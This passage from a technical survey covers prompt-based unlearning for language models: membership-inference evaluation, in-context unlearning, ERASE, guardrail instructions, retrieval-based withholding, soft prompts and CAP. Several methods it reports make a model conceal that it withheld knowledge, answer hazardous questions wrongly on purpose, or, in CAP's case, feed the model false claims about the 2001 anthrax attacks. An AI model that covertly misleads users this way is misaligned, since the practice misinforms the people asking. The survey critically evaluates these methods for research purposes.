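A false positive is a retrained model that the test labels as unlearned, and a true positive is an unlearned model that it labels correctly. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test with the highest true positive rate at any fixed false positive rate accepts $H_1$ when $p_u(f)/p_r(f)$ is above some threshold.

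Nobody can compute that ratio for a model with billions of parameters. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore replace the model with its losses on the forgotten examples:

$$\hat\Lambda = \frac{\prod_{(x,y)\in D_f} p_u\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)}{\prod_{(x,y)\in D_f} p_r\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)} .$$

Here $\ell(f(x),y)$ is the loss on example $x$ with true label $y$. The ratio is large when the model's losses are typical of unlearned models and unusual for retrained ones. With this shortcut, the test is no longer guaranteed to be the best possible, because a few losses contain less information than the parameters and because the products treat the losses on different examples as independent.

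To estimate the two distributions, the researchers fine-tuned ten "shadow models" on random subsets of the data, chosen so that five of them had trained on the forget set and five had not. They ran the unlearning method on the first five and recorded the results for the numerator. The other five stood in for retrained models. Each group of five gave the mean and variance of a Gaussian curve. Raw losses don't fit such a curve well, so the test actually uses the score

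$$\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the true label. Carlini and colleagues found that this score is roughly Gaussian.

Suppose that for the dull review the retrained models have an average $\phi$ of 2 (a probability of 88%) and the unlearned models an average of 3 (95%), both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that scores 3 is about 7.4 times as likely under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. For a false positive rate of 0.01, the threshold must be 3.16, since 1% of retrained models score higher. But 37% of the unlearned models also score above 3.16, so the true positive rate is 0.37 and the unlearning has failed. If the two distributions were identical, only 1% of the unlearned models would pass the threshold. A true positive rate near 0.01 therefore means success, because the test does no better than flagging one model in a hundred at random.

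The false positive rate is set this low because average accuracy can hide serious leaks. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks on a model's training data that have the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Only the first is a real threat to privacy.

LiRA-Forget provides stronger evidence when it shows that unlearning failed than when it suggests that unlearning worked. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that a weak attack's failure is little evidence that unlearning worked. The test here used five shadow models per side, which is very few for estimating a variance. Hayes and colleagues used 128 per side, and Carlini and colleagues used 64 to 256 in all. The models here were also fine-tuned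 for only one pass over 25,000 examples, so they may not have memorized much to begin with. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found that LiRA becomes much weaker when developers take ordinary precautions against overfitting. They also found that the examples it flags at very low false positive rates vary a lot between training runs, even with 256 shadow models. They studied classifiers for images and shopping records, but the warning about small samples applies here too.

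### Results on Bloom and Llama-2

The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Pawelczyk and colleagues used Bloom models from 2022, with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 2023. The models mainly labeled film reviews (SST-2), Amazon product reviews and news articles, and answered questions from the SQuAD dataset. Each unlearning request covered 1 to 20 examples.

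The main comparison tested in-context unlearning against gradient ascent on the 1.1-billion-parameter Bloom model, with results reported for the most competitive settings of each. In-context unlearning had the lower true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01 in 14 of 16 cases. With 5 and 10 deletions, gradient ascent did worse than leaving the model unchanged. One explanation is that it raised the loss on deleted examples too far, since an unusually high loss also reveals the deletion.

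Gradient ascent preserved more accuracy than in-context unlearning when there were few deletions. At 20 deletions, its accuracy on new examples dropped sharply, while in-context unlearning's stayed about level. In-context unlearning also worked better on larger Bloom models. On film reviews with 10 deletions, its improvement over no unlearning rose from 42% for the smallest model to 54% for the largest.

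Question answering was harder:

| SQuAD | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 deletions, no unlearning | 0.0241 | 72.0% |
| 5 deletions, in-context unlearning | 0.0183 | 68.7% |
| 10 deletions, no unlearning | 0.0247 | 72.2% |
| 10 deletions, in-context unlearning | 0.0140 | 60.3% |

(The paper's text puts the relative losses of accuracy at 5.5% and 16.7%, but these figures give 4.6% and 16.5%.)

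Random guessing achieves 0.01, so unlearning should remove the excess over 0.01. With 10 deletions the excess fell from 0.0147 to 0.0040, a cut of nearly three quarters, and with 5 deletions it fell by about two fifths. The larger cut came with a 12 percentage point drop in accuracy on questions the model had not been asked to forget, which is a large loss for removing a leak that was small to start with.

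A list of wrong answers at the top of every prompt can cause side effects even though it does not change the parameters the model uses for other tasks. These side effects disappear as soon as the operator removes the list.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

Pawelczyk and colleagues varied the prompt in three ways to find out why the method works, using the 1.1-billion-parameter Bloom model and a single deleted film review.

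The deleted review was first shown with its correct label. This made it easier to pick out with the test than when the label was wrong, so the extra examples alone don't explain the forgetting.

They then replaced the deleted review with a random training review that had a wrong label. At false positive rates of 0.01 and below, this worked much worse than using the deleted review itself. A wrong label near the top of the prompt evidently does more than lower the model's confidence in general.

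The last experiment varied the number of correct examples. Four or six usually worked best. With only two, as in the prompt above, the test separated deleted from unseen reviews better than it did with no unlearning, scoring 0.67 against 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The correct examples are meant to prevent this overcorrection, but two weren't enough.

A fairly shallow mechanism, copying, could partly explain these results. When the query is the deleted review, the same text already appears a few lines earlier in the prompt with the wrong label, which the model may repeat. LiRA-Forget uses the exact text of the deleted example, so it doesn't test whether a reworded version would bring the old confidence back.

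*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) makes two criticisms of the method. The first is that flipping labels tests a model's ability to classify text and reveals little about its knowledge. This is fair for the review and news tasks, where forgetting the label of one review is very different from forgetting a fact about a person. The second is that producing wrong outputs isn't true forgetting. This would be right if wrong answers were the goal, but Pawelczyk and colleagues wanted the model's confidence to match that of a retrained model, and a prompt that produces too many wrong answers fails their test.

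### Growing prompts and known targets

The method needs much less memory than gradient ascent because it runs the model without training it. On Llama-2, one deletion used about 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 65 for gradient ascent. However, queries slow down as deletions accumulate. After one deletion, a query took 0.42 seconds, about the same as for a model edited by gradient ascent (0.40). After 20 deletions, it took 1.64 seconds.

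Every deletion adds an example to the prompt. Going from 10 to 20 deletions added about 0.065 seconds per deletion, so at that rate a thousand deletions would add more than a minute to every query. The film reviews are short, and longer documents would fill the prompt sooner. Newer models accept much longer prompts, but the operator still pays to process the extra text with every query. Pawelczyk and colleagues considered larger deletion requests infeasible with this design. They suggest using the method as a patch until the developer can update or retrain the model.

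The operator must also have the exact examples to be forgotten and their labels. This is easy when a customer asks a company to delete a record from its fine-tuning data, but much harder when someone wants a model to forget whatever it learned about them from the web. And the operator has to keep the data it was asked to delete so that it can put it in the prompt.

Changing a label has an obvious meaning only for tasks with labels or short answers. Pawelczyk and colleagues left open how to use or evaluate the method for open-ended writing. When Gupta and colleagues tested the method on TOFU in 2026, its forget quality fell from 0.405 on the 1% split to 0.006 on the 10% split.

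### Leaving a topic out of a summary

Gallipoli and Cagliero (2025), in *In-Context Unlearning for Text Summarization using Large Language Models*, applied the idea to a task with longer outputs. They prompted three models of about 3 billion parameters to list the main aspects of a document and summarize each one, leaving out a forbidden aspect. For a set of news articles the forbidden aspect was health, and for a set of conversations it was job interviews.

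Every prompt contained a written instruction to exclude the forbidden aspect. One version contained only this instruction, and the other four also included as many as five solved examples. Depending on the version, the examples avoided the aspect altogether, replaced its summary with a refusal, left it out without comment, or included it in some cases and left it out in others.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on the dataset and then applied gradient ascent or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers and is the method from which NPO derives. The table shows how many times health still appeared in the output for 99 news articles with a health aspect.

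| Model | Instruction only | Best result with examples | Gradient ascent | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 52 | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 | 44 | 39 | 14 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 28 | 40 | 7 | 6 |

Even the best prompt left 28 mentions of health. Adding examples helped two of the models a little and made the third worse. On the conversations, all three models excluded job interviews best when given only the instruction. Gallipoli and Cagliero suggest that the topics there are so varied (more than 6,000, compared with six in the news set) that a few examples may bias the model. Gradient ascent removed most mentions of health but also produced very poor summaries of the aspects that should stay.

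DPO scored far higher on those other aspects. With Phi-4-mini on the news articles, its summaries scored 38.4 for word overlap with the reference summaries, against 12.8 for the instruction alone. Most of this gap comes from fine-tuning, which taught the model the style of the reference summaries, rather than from unlearning. The gap was nearly as large before the model was asked to exclude health, when the fine-tuned version scored 38.5 and the best prompted version 14.6.

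A more basic problem with calling this unlearning is that the prompted models had never trained on the dataset, so they had no forget set to unlearn. The health content was in the article they were given. The experiment tests whether a model can leave out a topic when told to. That ability is useful for a children's magazine, for example, but the experiment gives little evidence about whether examples in a prompt can cancel the influence of training data.

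With five examples in the prompt, Phi-4-mini took three times as long per summary as the retrained versions. When Gallipoli and Cagliero included the time for fine-tuning and unlearning, the prompted model was nearly ten times faster than DPO. That advantage shrinks with every further summary, because training happens once, whereas the longer prompt slows each one.

### Keeping task data in the prompt from the start

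In-context unlearning tries to offset the effect of data that has already changed a model's parameters in training. *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) presents ERASE, a method that keeps the data out of the parameters. (The paper came out in 2025 as *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*.) Instead of fine-tuning a model on a company's task data, ERASE selects a few examples from the data and places them in the prompt with correct labels. The parameters never change, so the data affects the model only through the examples chosen for the prompt.

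The choice of examples still matters for exact unlearning. If the operator picks them at random, deletion is trivial because the operator can replace a withdrawn example in the prompt with another random draw. For some tasks, a more careful choice gives better answers. Auto Chain-of-Thought embeds every example, groups the embeddings into $k$ clusters, and picks the example nearest the centre of each. Every example slightly affects where the centres lie, so deleting one that was never in the prompt could still change which others are selected. For exact unlearning, the operator would have to redo the clustering after each request.

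ERASE makes the clustering less sensitive by rounding the centres to a grid. Take a cluster of 1,000 examples on a line from 0 to 1, with its centre at 0.412 and grid points every 0.05. The centre rounds to 0.40. Deleting one example can move the centre by at most about 0.001, so it still rounds to 0.40, and the prompt stays as it was unless the deleted example was in it. Had the centre been at 0.4248, the deletion might have carried it past the midpoint at 0.425, and the operator would need to cluster again. (The real method works in many dimensions and shifts the grid by a random amount.)

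The chance that a deletion changes the clusters is roughly proportional to $1/(\epsilon|D|)$, where $\epsilon$ is the grid spacing and $|D|$ the number of examples. Reclustering takes time proportional to $|D|$. The two factors of $|D|$ cancel, so the expected time per deletion doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. It doesn't depend on the size of the language model either, since the operator never retrains it. A coarser grid reduces the expected time but makes the clusters less accurate. Muresanu and colleagues used a spacing of 0.05.

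ERASE was tested on 15 difficult language tasks with the original LLaMA model from 2023. It did better than Auto Chain-of-Thought on three of the four tasks where the two were compared. With three or four examples in the prompt, it matched fine-tuning on several tasks but fell well short on others, and the paper gives no explanation for the difference.

As with in-context unlearning, the savings on deletion come at the price of longer prompts. Muresanu and colleagues calculate how many queries the operator can answer per deletion before fine-tuning becomes the cheaper choice:

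$$C = \frac{U_{\text{fine-tuning}} - U_{\text{prompt}}}{I_{\text{prompt}} - I_{\text{fine-tuning}}} ,$$

where $U$ is the cost of one deletion and $I$ the cost of one query. On a task about sports, a deletion from the fine-tuned model took 71 trillion arithmetic operations, because on average it meant repeating half the training. A deletion with ERASE took practically none. Each query took 7.0 billion operations with the fine-tuned model and 20.7 billion with two examples in the prompt. The break-even point is therefore about 5,200 queries per deletion, and with four examples it drops to about 2,600. On a dialogue task with longer texts, the same calculation gives about 440 for two examples. (The paper's table has 40 there, apparently through a slip in the exponent.)

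A busy service could easily answer more than 5,200 queries between two deletion requests, in which case fine-tuning would take less compute. Collecting requests and retraining once for the whole batch would also favour fine-tuning. A larger dataset would favour the prompt-based method, since retraining would take more compute while the prompt stayed the same length.

ERASE deletes data exactly, which in-context unlearning can't guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the task data that the operator kept out of training, so ERASE can't remove a novel or a home address that the model memorized during its original training. Someone who can compare the system before and after a deletion may also be able to work out what the operator removed.

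## Written instructions and learned prefixes

In-context unlearning needs the exact examples to be forgotten and their labels, but a written instruction needs only the name of a subject. Before every query, the operator inserts text telling the model to withhold that subject. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, 2024) tested how well this works. For the Harry Potter novels, they told the model to answer as if it had never known the books and to keep the unlearning secret.

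Thaker and colleagues proposed instructions, and filters that check the query or the answer, as baselines for evaluating unlearning methods. They called both guardrails. Most unlearning benchmarks test only a model's outputs, which an instruction can change with almost no effort. A method that requires building a special dataset and retraining the model should therefore do better than a sentence of text. If it doesn't, either the method isn't worth the extra work or the benchmark can't detect what that work achieved. Thaker and colleagues didn't claim that guardrails remove anything from the model. They assumed a user who can only send queries and who asks ordinary questions without trying to break the system.

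### Instructions on three benchmarks

The Harry Potter test has 300 questions. A grader based on GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books, so a lower score indicates better unlearning. The instruction halved the score of Llama-2-7B, but only 20 steps of WHP fine-tuning lowered it further. Llama-2-13B with the instruction scored lower than that fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 with the instruction scored lower than every Llama-2 model, fine-tuned or not. The last two results compare larger models with smaller ones, so they don't show that an instruction works better than training. GPT-4 also got its low score by refusing to answer, which would fail the test of output-space unlearning.

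The instruction had side effects on questions unrelated to Harry Potter. These are the accuracies of Llama-2-7B on four multiple-choice tests:

| Test | Original | WHP, 120 steps | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 74.4% | 72.4% | 63.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.0% | 41.4% | 45.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| HellaSwag | 57.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% |

The first three tests cover school science, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday scene. Random guessing among its four options would score 25%, so the instruction left the model worse than chance on a task unrelated to the novels.

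On TOFU, the instruction didn't change the answers. The model had just been trained on the 4,000 questions and mostly repeated the memorized answers word for word, and that training may have weakened its response to other instructions. Thaker and colleagues therefore tried filters on the model's output. When they asked GPT-4 whether each answer contained information about a forgotten author, it blocked 92% to 98% of the answers it should have, and over 99% of the questions about other authors still got correct answers. Llama-2-7B was a poor filter for longer lists of names. On the 5% split, it blocked so many answers that only 10% of the questions about other authors got a correct answer.

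A plain text search for the forgotten names did about as well as GPT-4. It caught 92% to 100% of the forget questions and blocked none of the others. The search did this well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. It would miss a question that described Lena Vogt only as "the doctor who founded the clinic with Omar Diaz".

For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues told Zephyr-7B to answer incorrectly if the query could be used to create a weapon. They also tried filtering the input with Llama-2-7B, which first checked whether a question touched on biology or computer science, and then whether it would suit a general college exam. If the question was too specialized, Zephyr-7B received an instruction to give a random incorrect answer. Otherwise, Zephyr-7B received only the question.

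| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | College biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 68.1% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 63.2% | 57.1% |
| Instruction on every question | 48.7% | 39.8% | 54.9% | 46.1% |
| Instruction on flagged questions | 47.5% | 37.4% | 66.7% | 56.6% |

RMU removed far more of the hazardous knowledge than either kind of instruction. A model that fully followed an instruction to answer incorrectly would score 0% on four-option questions, well below the 25% expected from a model without the knowledge. If it chose its wrong answers at random, a user could repeat a question until three options had appeared, and the remaining one would be correct.

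### Why a standing instruction costs accuracy

The last two rows of the table show about the same amount of forgetting, but MMLU accuracy fell by 12 points when the instruction was attached to every question and by 1.5 points when it was attached to only flagged ones. The two instructions were worded differently, which may explain part of the difference, but most of the lost accuracy seems to come from attaching an instruction to questions it doesn't concern.

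A conditional instruction can lower accuracy on ordinary questions because it gives the model a second task, deciding whether each question is forbidden while answering it. Suppose a model normally gets 70% of ordinary questions right but wrongly treats one in ten as forbidden and answers those incorrectly. Its accuracy falls to 63%. Ordinary questions far outnumber forbidden ones in most uses, so even a small rate of such errors does more harm than good.

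The other cause is that any added text, even if irrelevant, changes the model's predictions. HellaSwag questions contain nothing that a model could mistake for Harry Potter, so misclassification is unlikely to explain the collapse there. Thaker and colleagues suggest that the models are very sensitive to how a question is presented.

Liu and colleagues instructed five models not to give correct answers to questions on the hazardous subjects. The last column below shows the fall in biology accuracy divided by the fall in MMLU accuracy, so a higher number means a more selective effect.

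| Model (parameters) | WMDP biology | MMLU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (7 billion) | 64.2% → 63.2% | 58.9% → 57.8% | 0.9 |
| Yi-34B-Chat (34 billion) | 76.2% → 43.0% | 72.8% → 61.0% | 2.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (47 billion) | 71.6% → 46.4% | 67.7% → 61.9% | 4.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct (141 billion) | 77.3% → 56.4% | 73.9% → 69.8% | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat (236 billion) | 76.5% → 54.4% | 74.7% → 71.2% | 6.3 |

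Zephyr-7B hardly responded. Yi-34B-Chat forgot the most but also lost nearly 12 points of general accuracy. The two largest models forgot less than Yi but confined the effect better, losing much less general accuracy. No model's accuracy on the targeted material fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues say that such methods depend on a model's ability to follow instructions, which fits these results. However, the five models, from 2023 and 2024, differ in much more than size.

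Zephyr-7B couldn't apply an instruction to one subject without affecting related subjects. When Liu and colleagues told it to get economics questions wrong, its accuracy on them rose from 58.1% to 61.5%, while its accuracy on econometrics, which was supposed to stay the same, fell from 47.4% to 43.0%. In the same experiment, accuracy fell by 4 points on law, which was the target, and by 7 points on jurisprudence, which was not.

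Results on more recent models are also mixed, and a model capable of following an instruction evidently may not follow it. In *CAP*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an unoptimized prompt as a baseline on GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than any in the table. Biology accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 85.0%, and MMLU fell slightly more, from 84.7% to 80.1%. On DeepSeek-V3, the same baseline lowered biology accuracy by 15 points and MMLU by 5.

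The wording of the instruction probably matters as much. All three papers tested Zephyr-7B, each with its own instruction. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell by 1, 11 and 15 points, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1, 6 and 12 points respectively. The instructions that lowered biology accuracy more also lowered MMLU accuracy more.

Despite these weaknesses, such baselines are still worth testing. Lizzo and Heck describe BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that combines forget questions with unrelated retain questions and inserts forbidden terms into harmless ones. Existing methods often did much worse on these mixed queries, and simple baselines sometimes beat more sophisticated methods.

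### Retrieving the instruction when it applies

An operator can avoid much of the general damage by storing instructions and adding one to the prompt only when the query calls for it. Many systems can already do this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program, called the retriever, finds passages related to the query in an external collection of documents and adds them to the prompt, usually to supply facts the model lacks or has wrong.

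Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, use the same mechanism to make a model withhold facts. For each target, they add a two-part entry to the store. The retrieval component describes the target so that the retriever will match the entry to questions about it. The constraint component, written by a language model, is a requirement to keep the target confidential.

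An entry for Lena Vogt could contain a description of her as a doctor who founded a clinic with Omar Diaz, then a requirement to decline all questions about her. If a user asks what Vogt does for a living, the retriever finds the entry and the model receives both parts with the question. If the user asks about volcanoes, the model does not receive the entry.

The operator can also prompt the target model for more information about the subject and add it to the retrieval component. Wang, Zhu and colleagues do this because a model can reconstruct a forgotten fact from related ones. Like any wider filter, a longer entry catches more indirect questions about Vogt's profession, but also more harmless questions about Diaz.

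An operator needs only a concept's name to hide it and can generate the rest, but hiding a particular training example requires knowing which text it is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues criticize in-context unlearning for having to store sensitive examples. However, each entry in their own store can only match questions it resembles, so the store also becomes a list of the things its owner wants to hide.

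The paper reports that the method worked on the open model Llama-2-7B-chat and on closed models including GPT-4o and Gemini. It also says that the method completely blocks normal users' access to the hidden knowledge. That claim is too strong, because the retriever can miss a relevant query, and the model then answers as usual. The model can also receive the confidentiality requirement and ignore it, as GPT-4.1 largely ignored the plain instruction in *CAP*.

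Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGON*, try to make the instruction itself more effective. A small detection module flags queries that concern the forget set. For each flagged query, a separate guard model writes chain-of-thought instructions, which give the main model reasoning steps to work through before it answers. The idea is that a model is more likely to withhold an answer if its prompt contains reasons as well as an order. *DRAGON* requires no retain set, so it is useful for a company that knows what it must hide but doesn't have its supplier's training data.

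The operator adds the text to each query separately, so the text can differ from one user to the next. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* describes a need for this in companies, where an internal assistant should give confidential information to employees and withhold it from outsiders. A single edit to the parameters could not do both.

### Soft prompts

Writing an instruction involves trial and error, and the best wording for one model may not suit another. A soft prompt replaces the wording with numbers that training can adjust. It consists of $p$ vectors, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p$, placed before the embeddings of the user's query and with the same dimension as those embeddings. The network processes these vectors like word embeddings, although they needn't correspond to real words.

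Bhaila, Van and Wu (2025), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, apply this to unlearning with a method called SPUL. They train only the vectors $\phi$ and keep the parameters $\theta$ frozen. In the notation used earlier for parameter-editing methods, they minimize

$$L(\phi) = L_f + \alpha L_r + \beta L_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where

$$L_f = -\sum_{D_f} \log \pi_\theta(\bar y \mid \phi, x),$$

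$$L_r = -\sum_{D_r} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \phi, x),$$

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{D_r} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \phi, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term, $L_f$, trains the model to answer forget examples with a noncommittal word instead of the true label. For each forget example, $\bar y$ is chosen at random from a list of such words, including "neutral", "unknown" and "none". Unlike the gradient ascent objective, $L_f$ has a lower bound, because minimizing it raises the probability of a specific answer, $\bar y$.

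The second term keeps the model's answers to retained examples correct, using their true labels $y$. The third compares the model's full set of output probabilities with and without the soft prompt. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The second and third terms can conflict. If the original model gives the right answer a probability of 70%, $L_r$ pushes it towards 100% and $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ pulls it back towards 70%. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between them.

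Bhaila and colleagues built three forget sets: 1,425 SST-2 film reviews that mention certain people, 5,081 Yelp reviews that fall into certain clusters of similar texts, and 900 biosecurity questions from WMDP. They paired the WMDP questions with a retain set of general science questions from SciQ. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on all the data, then trained the soft prompt. The table gives accuracy after each step, with NPO (plus a retain term) for comparison.

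| Data | Measure | Fine-tuned model | SPUL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | forget set | 99.7% | 13.0% | 1.8% |
| SST-2 | new examples to retain | 95.6% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Yelp | forget set | 99.5% | 55.0% | 44.8% |
| Yelp | new examples to retain | 98.4% | 89.6% | 96.4% |
| WMDP and SciQ | forget set | 98.1% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| WMDP and SciQ | new examples to retain | 91.8% | 89.7% | 84.0% |

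SPUL suppressed the labels well on the film reviews and the science questions, with little loss of performance on the retained data. It was less effective on the Yelp reviews. Bhaila and colleagues suspect that these longer texts give the model more context, which limits what the prefix can suppress.

NPO had lower forget accuracy throughout, but the soft prompt did better on ARC-Challenge, a test that neither method had trained for. After unlearning the biosecurity questions, the model with the soft prompt scored 62.0%, about the same as the original model's 61.7%, while the model edited by NPO scored 29.2%.

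These forget scores are too low compared with those of the retrained model, which would probably classify most of the 1,425 film reviews correctly and get about a quarter of the biosecurity questions right by guessing. SPUL makes the model stop answering a category of questions. An operator may want that for biosecurity, but someone who asks for their film review to be deleted isn't asking for that.

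The soft prompt also affects texts it was not trained on. On new film reviews that mention the same people, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 16.1%. Bhaila and colleagues plotted the network's final representations with and without the soft prompt. Reviews originally grouped by sentiment, but adding the soft prompt moved the forget reviews away from the rest and mixed the positive and negative ones among them. Because the same vectors precede every query, the network itself has to separate forget reviews from other reviews. This requires enough training examples. With only a quarter of the forget set for training, accuracy on the new forget reviews was 39.8%, compared with 17.4% for the full set under the same settings.

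A soft prompt has far fewer parameters than the model. Bhaila and colleagues usually used 30 vectors and report 1.19 million trained parameters, against 6.74 billion in Llama-2-7B. (Thirty vectors of that model's width, 4,096, would contain only about 123,000.) Training the soft prompt still took about as long as training with NPO or gradient difference, at around 1,020 seconds on a GPU for one pass over the film reviews.

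Training time is similar because the loss is computed from the model's output, while the vectors enter at the input. To find out how a small change in $\phi$ would change the loss, the software has to work backwards through every layer in between, using each layer's weights. The weights stay fixed, but the operator must have them, so sending queries and reading replies isn't enough. Ordinary commercial interfaces also accept only text, so a customer couldn't submit the finished vectors. The vectors have meaning only for the network they were trained with, so an operator who changes models has to train new ones.

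### A small model that writes the prefix

Controllable Alignment Prompting (CAP) learns its prefixes, as SPUL does, but they are in ordinary words, so they work on models whose weights are secret. Wang, Guo and colleagues train a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write a new prefix for each query, while the larger model that answers the query stays frozen.

Ordinary gradient training can't do this directly. An embedding can move by a thousandth, and the loss changes by a correspondingly small amount. A written prefix changes only by whole tokens, and no token lies a thousandth of the way from "always" to "never". With a closed model there is also no way to calculate gradients through the network. Reinforcement learning needs neither. The small model produces several prefixes at random according to its current probabilities, each prefix gets a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded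 ones more likely. In its basic form this relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\psi\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(c \mid q)\big],$$

where $\psi$ stands for the small model's parameters, $c$ for the prefix it writes after query $q$, and $R$ for the reward. The gradient on the right passes only through the small model. The large one contributes the answer from which $R$ is calculated.

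In the first stage, training, the small model writes two kinds of prefix for each question. Forgetting prefixes should make the large model miss the correct answer, and retaining prefixes should help it find that answer. The large model, here Llama-2-7B, answers the question once with each prefix. The reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\mathrm{VIB}} + \lambda_2 R_{\mathrm{label}} + \lambda_3 R_{\mathrm{len}} .$$

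$R_{\mathrm{label}}$ checks the answer against the correct one, rewarding a mismatch on forgetting tasks and a match on retaining tasks. $R_{\mathrm{len}}$ is highest for prefixes near a chosen length. $R_{\mathrm{VIB}}$, named after a technique called the variational information bottleneck, gives credit for degrees of closeness. In theory it penalizes any information about the correct answer in the responses to forgetting prefixes. In practice Wang, Guo and colleagues turn the question, the correct answer and the response into embeddings, $z_q$, $z_a$ and $z_f$, and use

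$$\lVert z_f - z_a\rVert - \lVert z_f - z_q\rVert .$$

The formula favours responses that are on topic but wrong. For example, a response at a distance of 0.9 from the correct answer and 0.5 from the question scores 0.4, while a response that gives the correct answer, at distances of 0.1 and 0.6, scores −0.5. For retaining prefixes, a second part of $R_{\mathrm{VIB}}$ rewards responses that are closer to their own correct answer than to the answers to other questions.

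Learning from such rewards can be unstable, because one prefix that earns a high reward by chance may lead to an update that makes the small model worse. The training algorithm is a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The algorithm also keeps four earlier versions of the small model and penalizes the current one for moving too far from the nearest of them. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions ended at 27.8% with one earlier version and 24.8% with four.

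In the second stage, when a user sends a query, the small model writes several candidate prefixes for it. The large model is given a fixed "self-check" instruction to choose the most suitable prefix, or adjust it slightly, and then answer. Replacing this choice with a random one made the results only moderately worse.

The small model trained only with Llama-2-7B, but its prefixes also worked on other models. Each cell below shows accuracy on WMDP biology, then MMLU.

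| Model | Original | Plain instruction | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% / 54.1% | 53.1% / 47.8% | 24.8% / 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.6% / 79.5% | 68.7% / 66.8% | 32.5% / 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.8% / 84.7% | 85.0% / 80.1% | 35.9% / 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.6% / 84.5% | 68.4% / 79.8% | 30.3% / 82.4% |

CAP lowered biology accuracy far more than the plain instruction did, and it lowered MMLU accuracy less in all four models. Wang, Guo and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about 200 famous people that scores the similarity between a model's answers and reference texts. GPT-4.1's similarity score fell from 87.6 to 7.5 with CAP and to 69.8 with the plain instruction.

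The published prefixes raise doubts about what these numbers mean. One question asks how the anthrax spores in the 2001 US attacks were spread, and the correct answer is by post. The prefixes state that the spores were mainly released into the air in public places, and attribute this to official investigations. The large model then chooses the airborne option. CAP therefore gave the model false evidence rather than an instruction to withhold information. Someone who asked the question out of curiosity would be misinformed about a well-known event.

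The prefixes also mention the correct answer in order to deny it. On a question about a hacking tool, one prefix dismisses "Option C" by name, and C is correct. The small model could do this because its starting prompt has a slot for the question's correct answer. That is reasonable in training, but a real user's question arrives without an answer key. The published procedure uses the same starting prompt in both stages. If the tests filled in the slot too, the low scores would mainly show that a confident false claim can talk a large model out of an answer it knows. (The example prefixes also run to 40 words or so, although the default limit in the experiments was 16 tokens.)

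Even if the scores hold up, every reply is delayed because the small model has to finish writing before the large one can start. The prefix also takes up some of the prompt.

### What access each method needs

These methods differ most in what the operator must be able to do with the model.

| Method | Access to the model | Material the operator must have |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | send text | the name of the subject |
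| Retrieval | send text, through a retriever and store the operator controls | a concept's name, or the text to be hidden |
| DRAGON | send text, through a detector and a guard model | no retain set |
| SPUL | read the weights in training; insert vectors in use | labelled forget and retain sets |
| CAP | send text, many times over in training | labelled forget and retain sets, and a small model to train |

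A company that rents a closed model can use every method here except SPUL, but CAP's training queries could become expensive. The published settings use six prefixes per question and five passes over the data, so a thousand training questions require 30,000 answers from the large model. Wang, Guo and colleagues left joint training with DeepSeek-V3 out of their main experiments because waiting for replies over the internet made it too slow. Their results on GPT-4.1 suggest that training with a small open model and transferring the prefixes avoids this problem.

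An operator who can use SPUL has access to the model's weights and could edit them instead. But soft prompts allow one copy of the model to serve several customers with different forget sets, using a separate short list of vectors for each customer. Deleting the vectors restores the original model.

All five methods require the operator to control how users reach the model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues explicitly state the condition that normal users can reach it only through the retriever. Nobody can enforce this for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the prefix.

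## Deciding which prompts to alter

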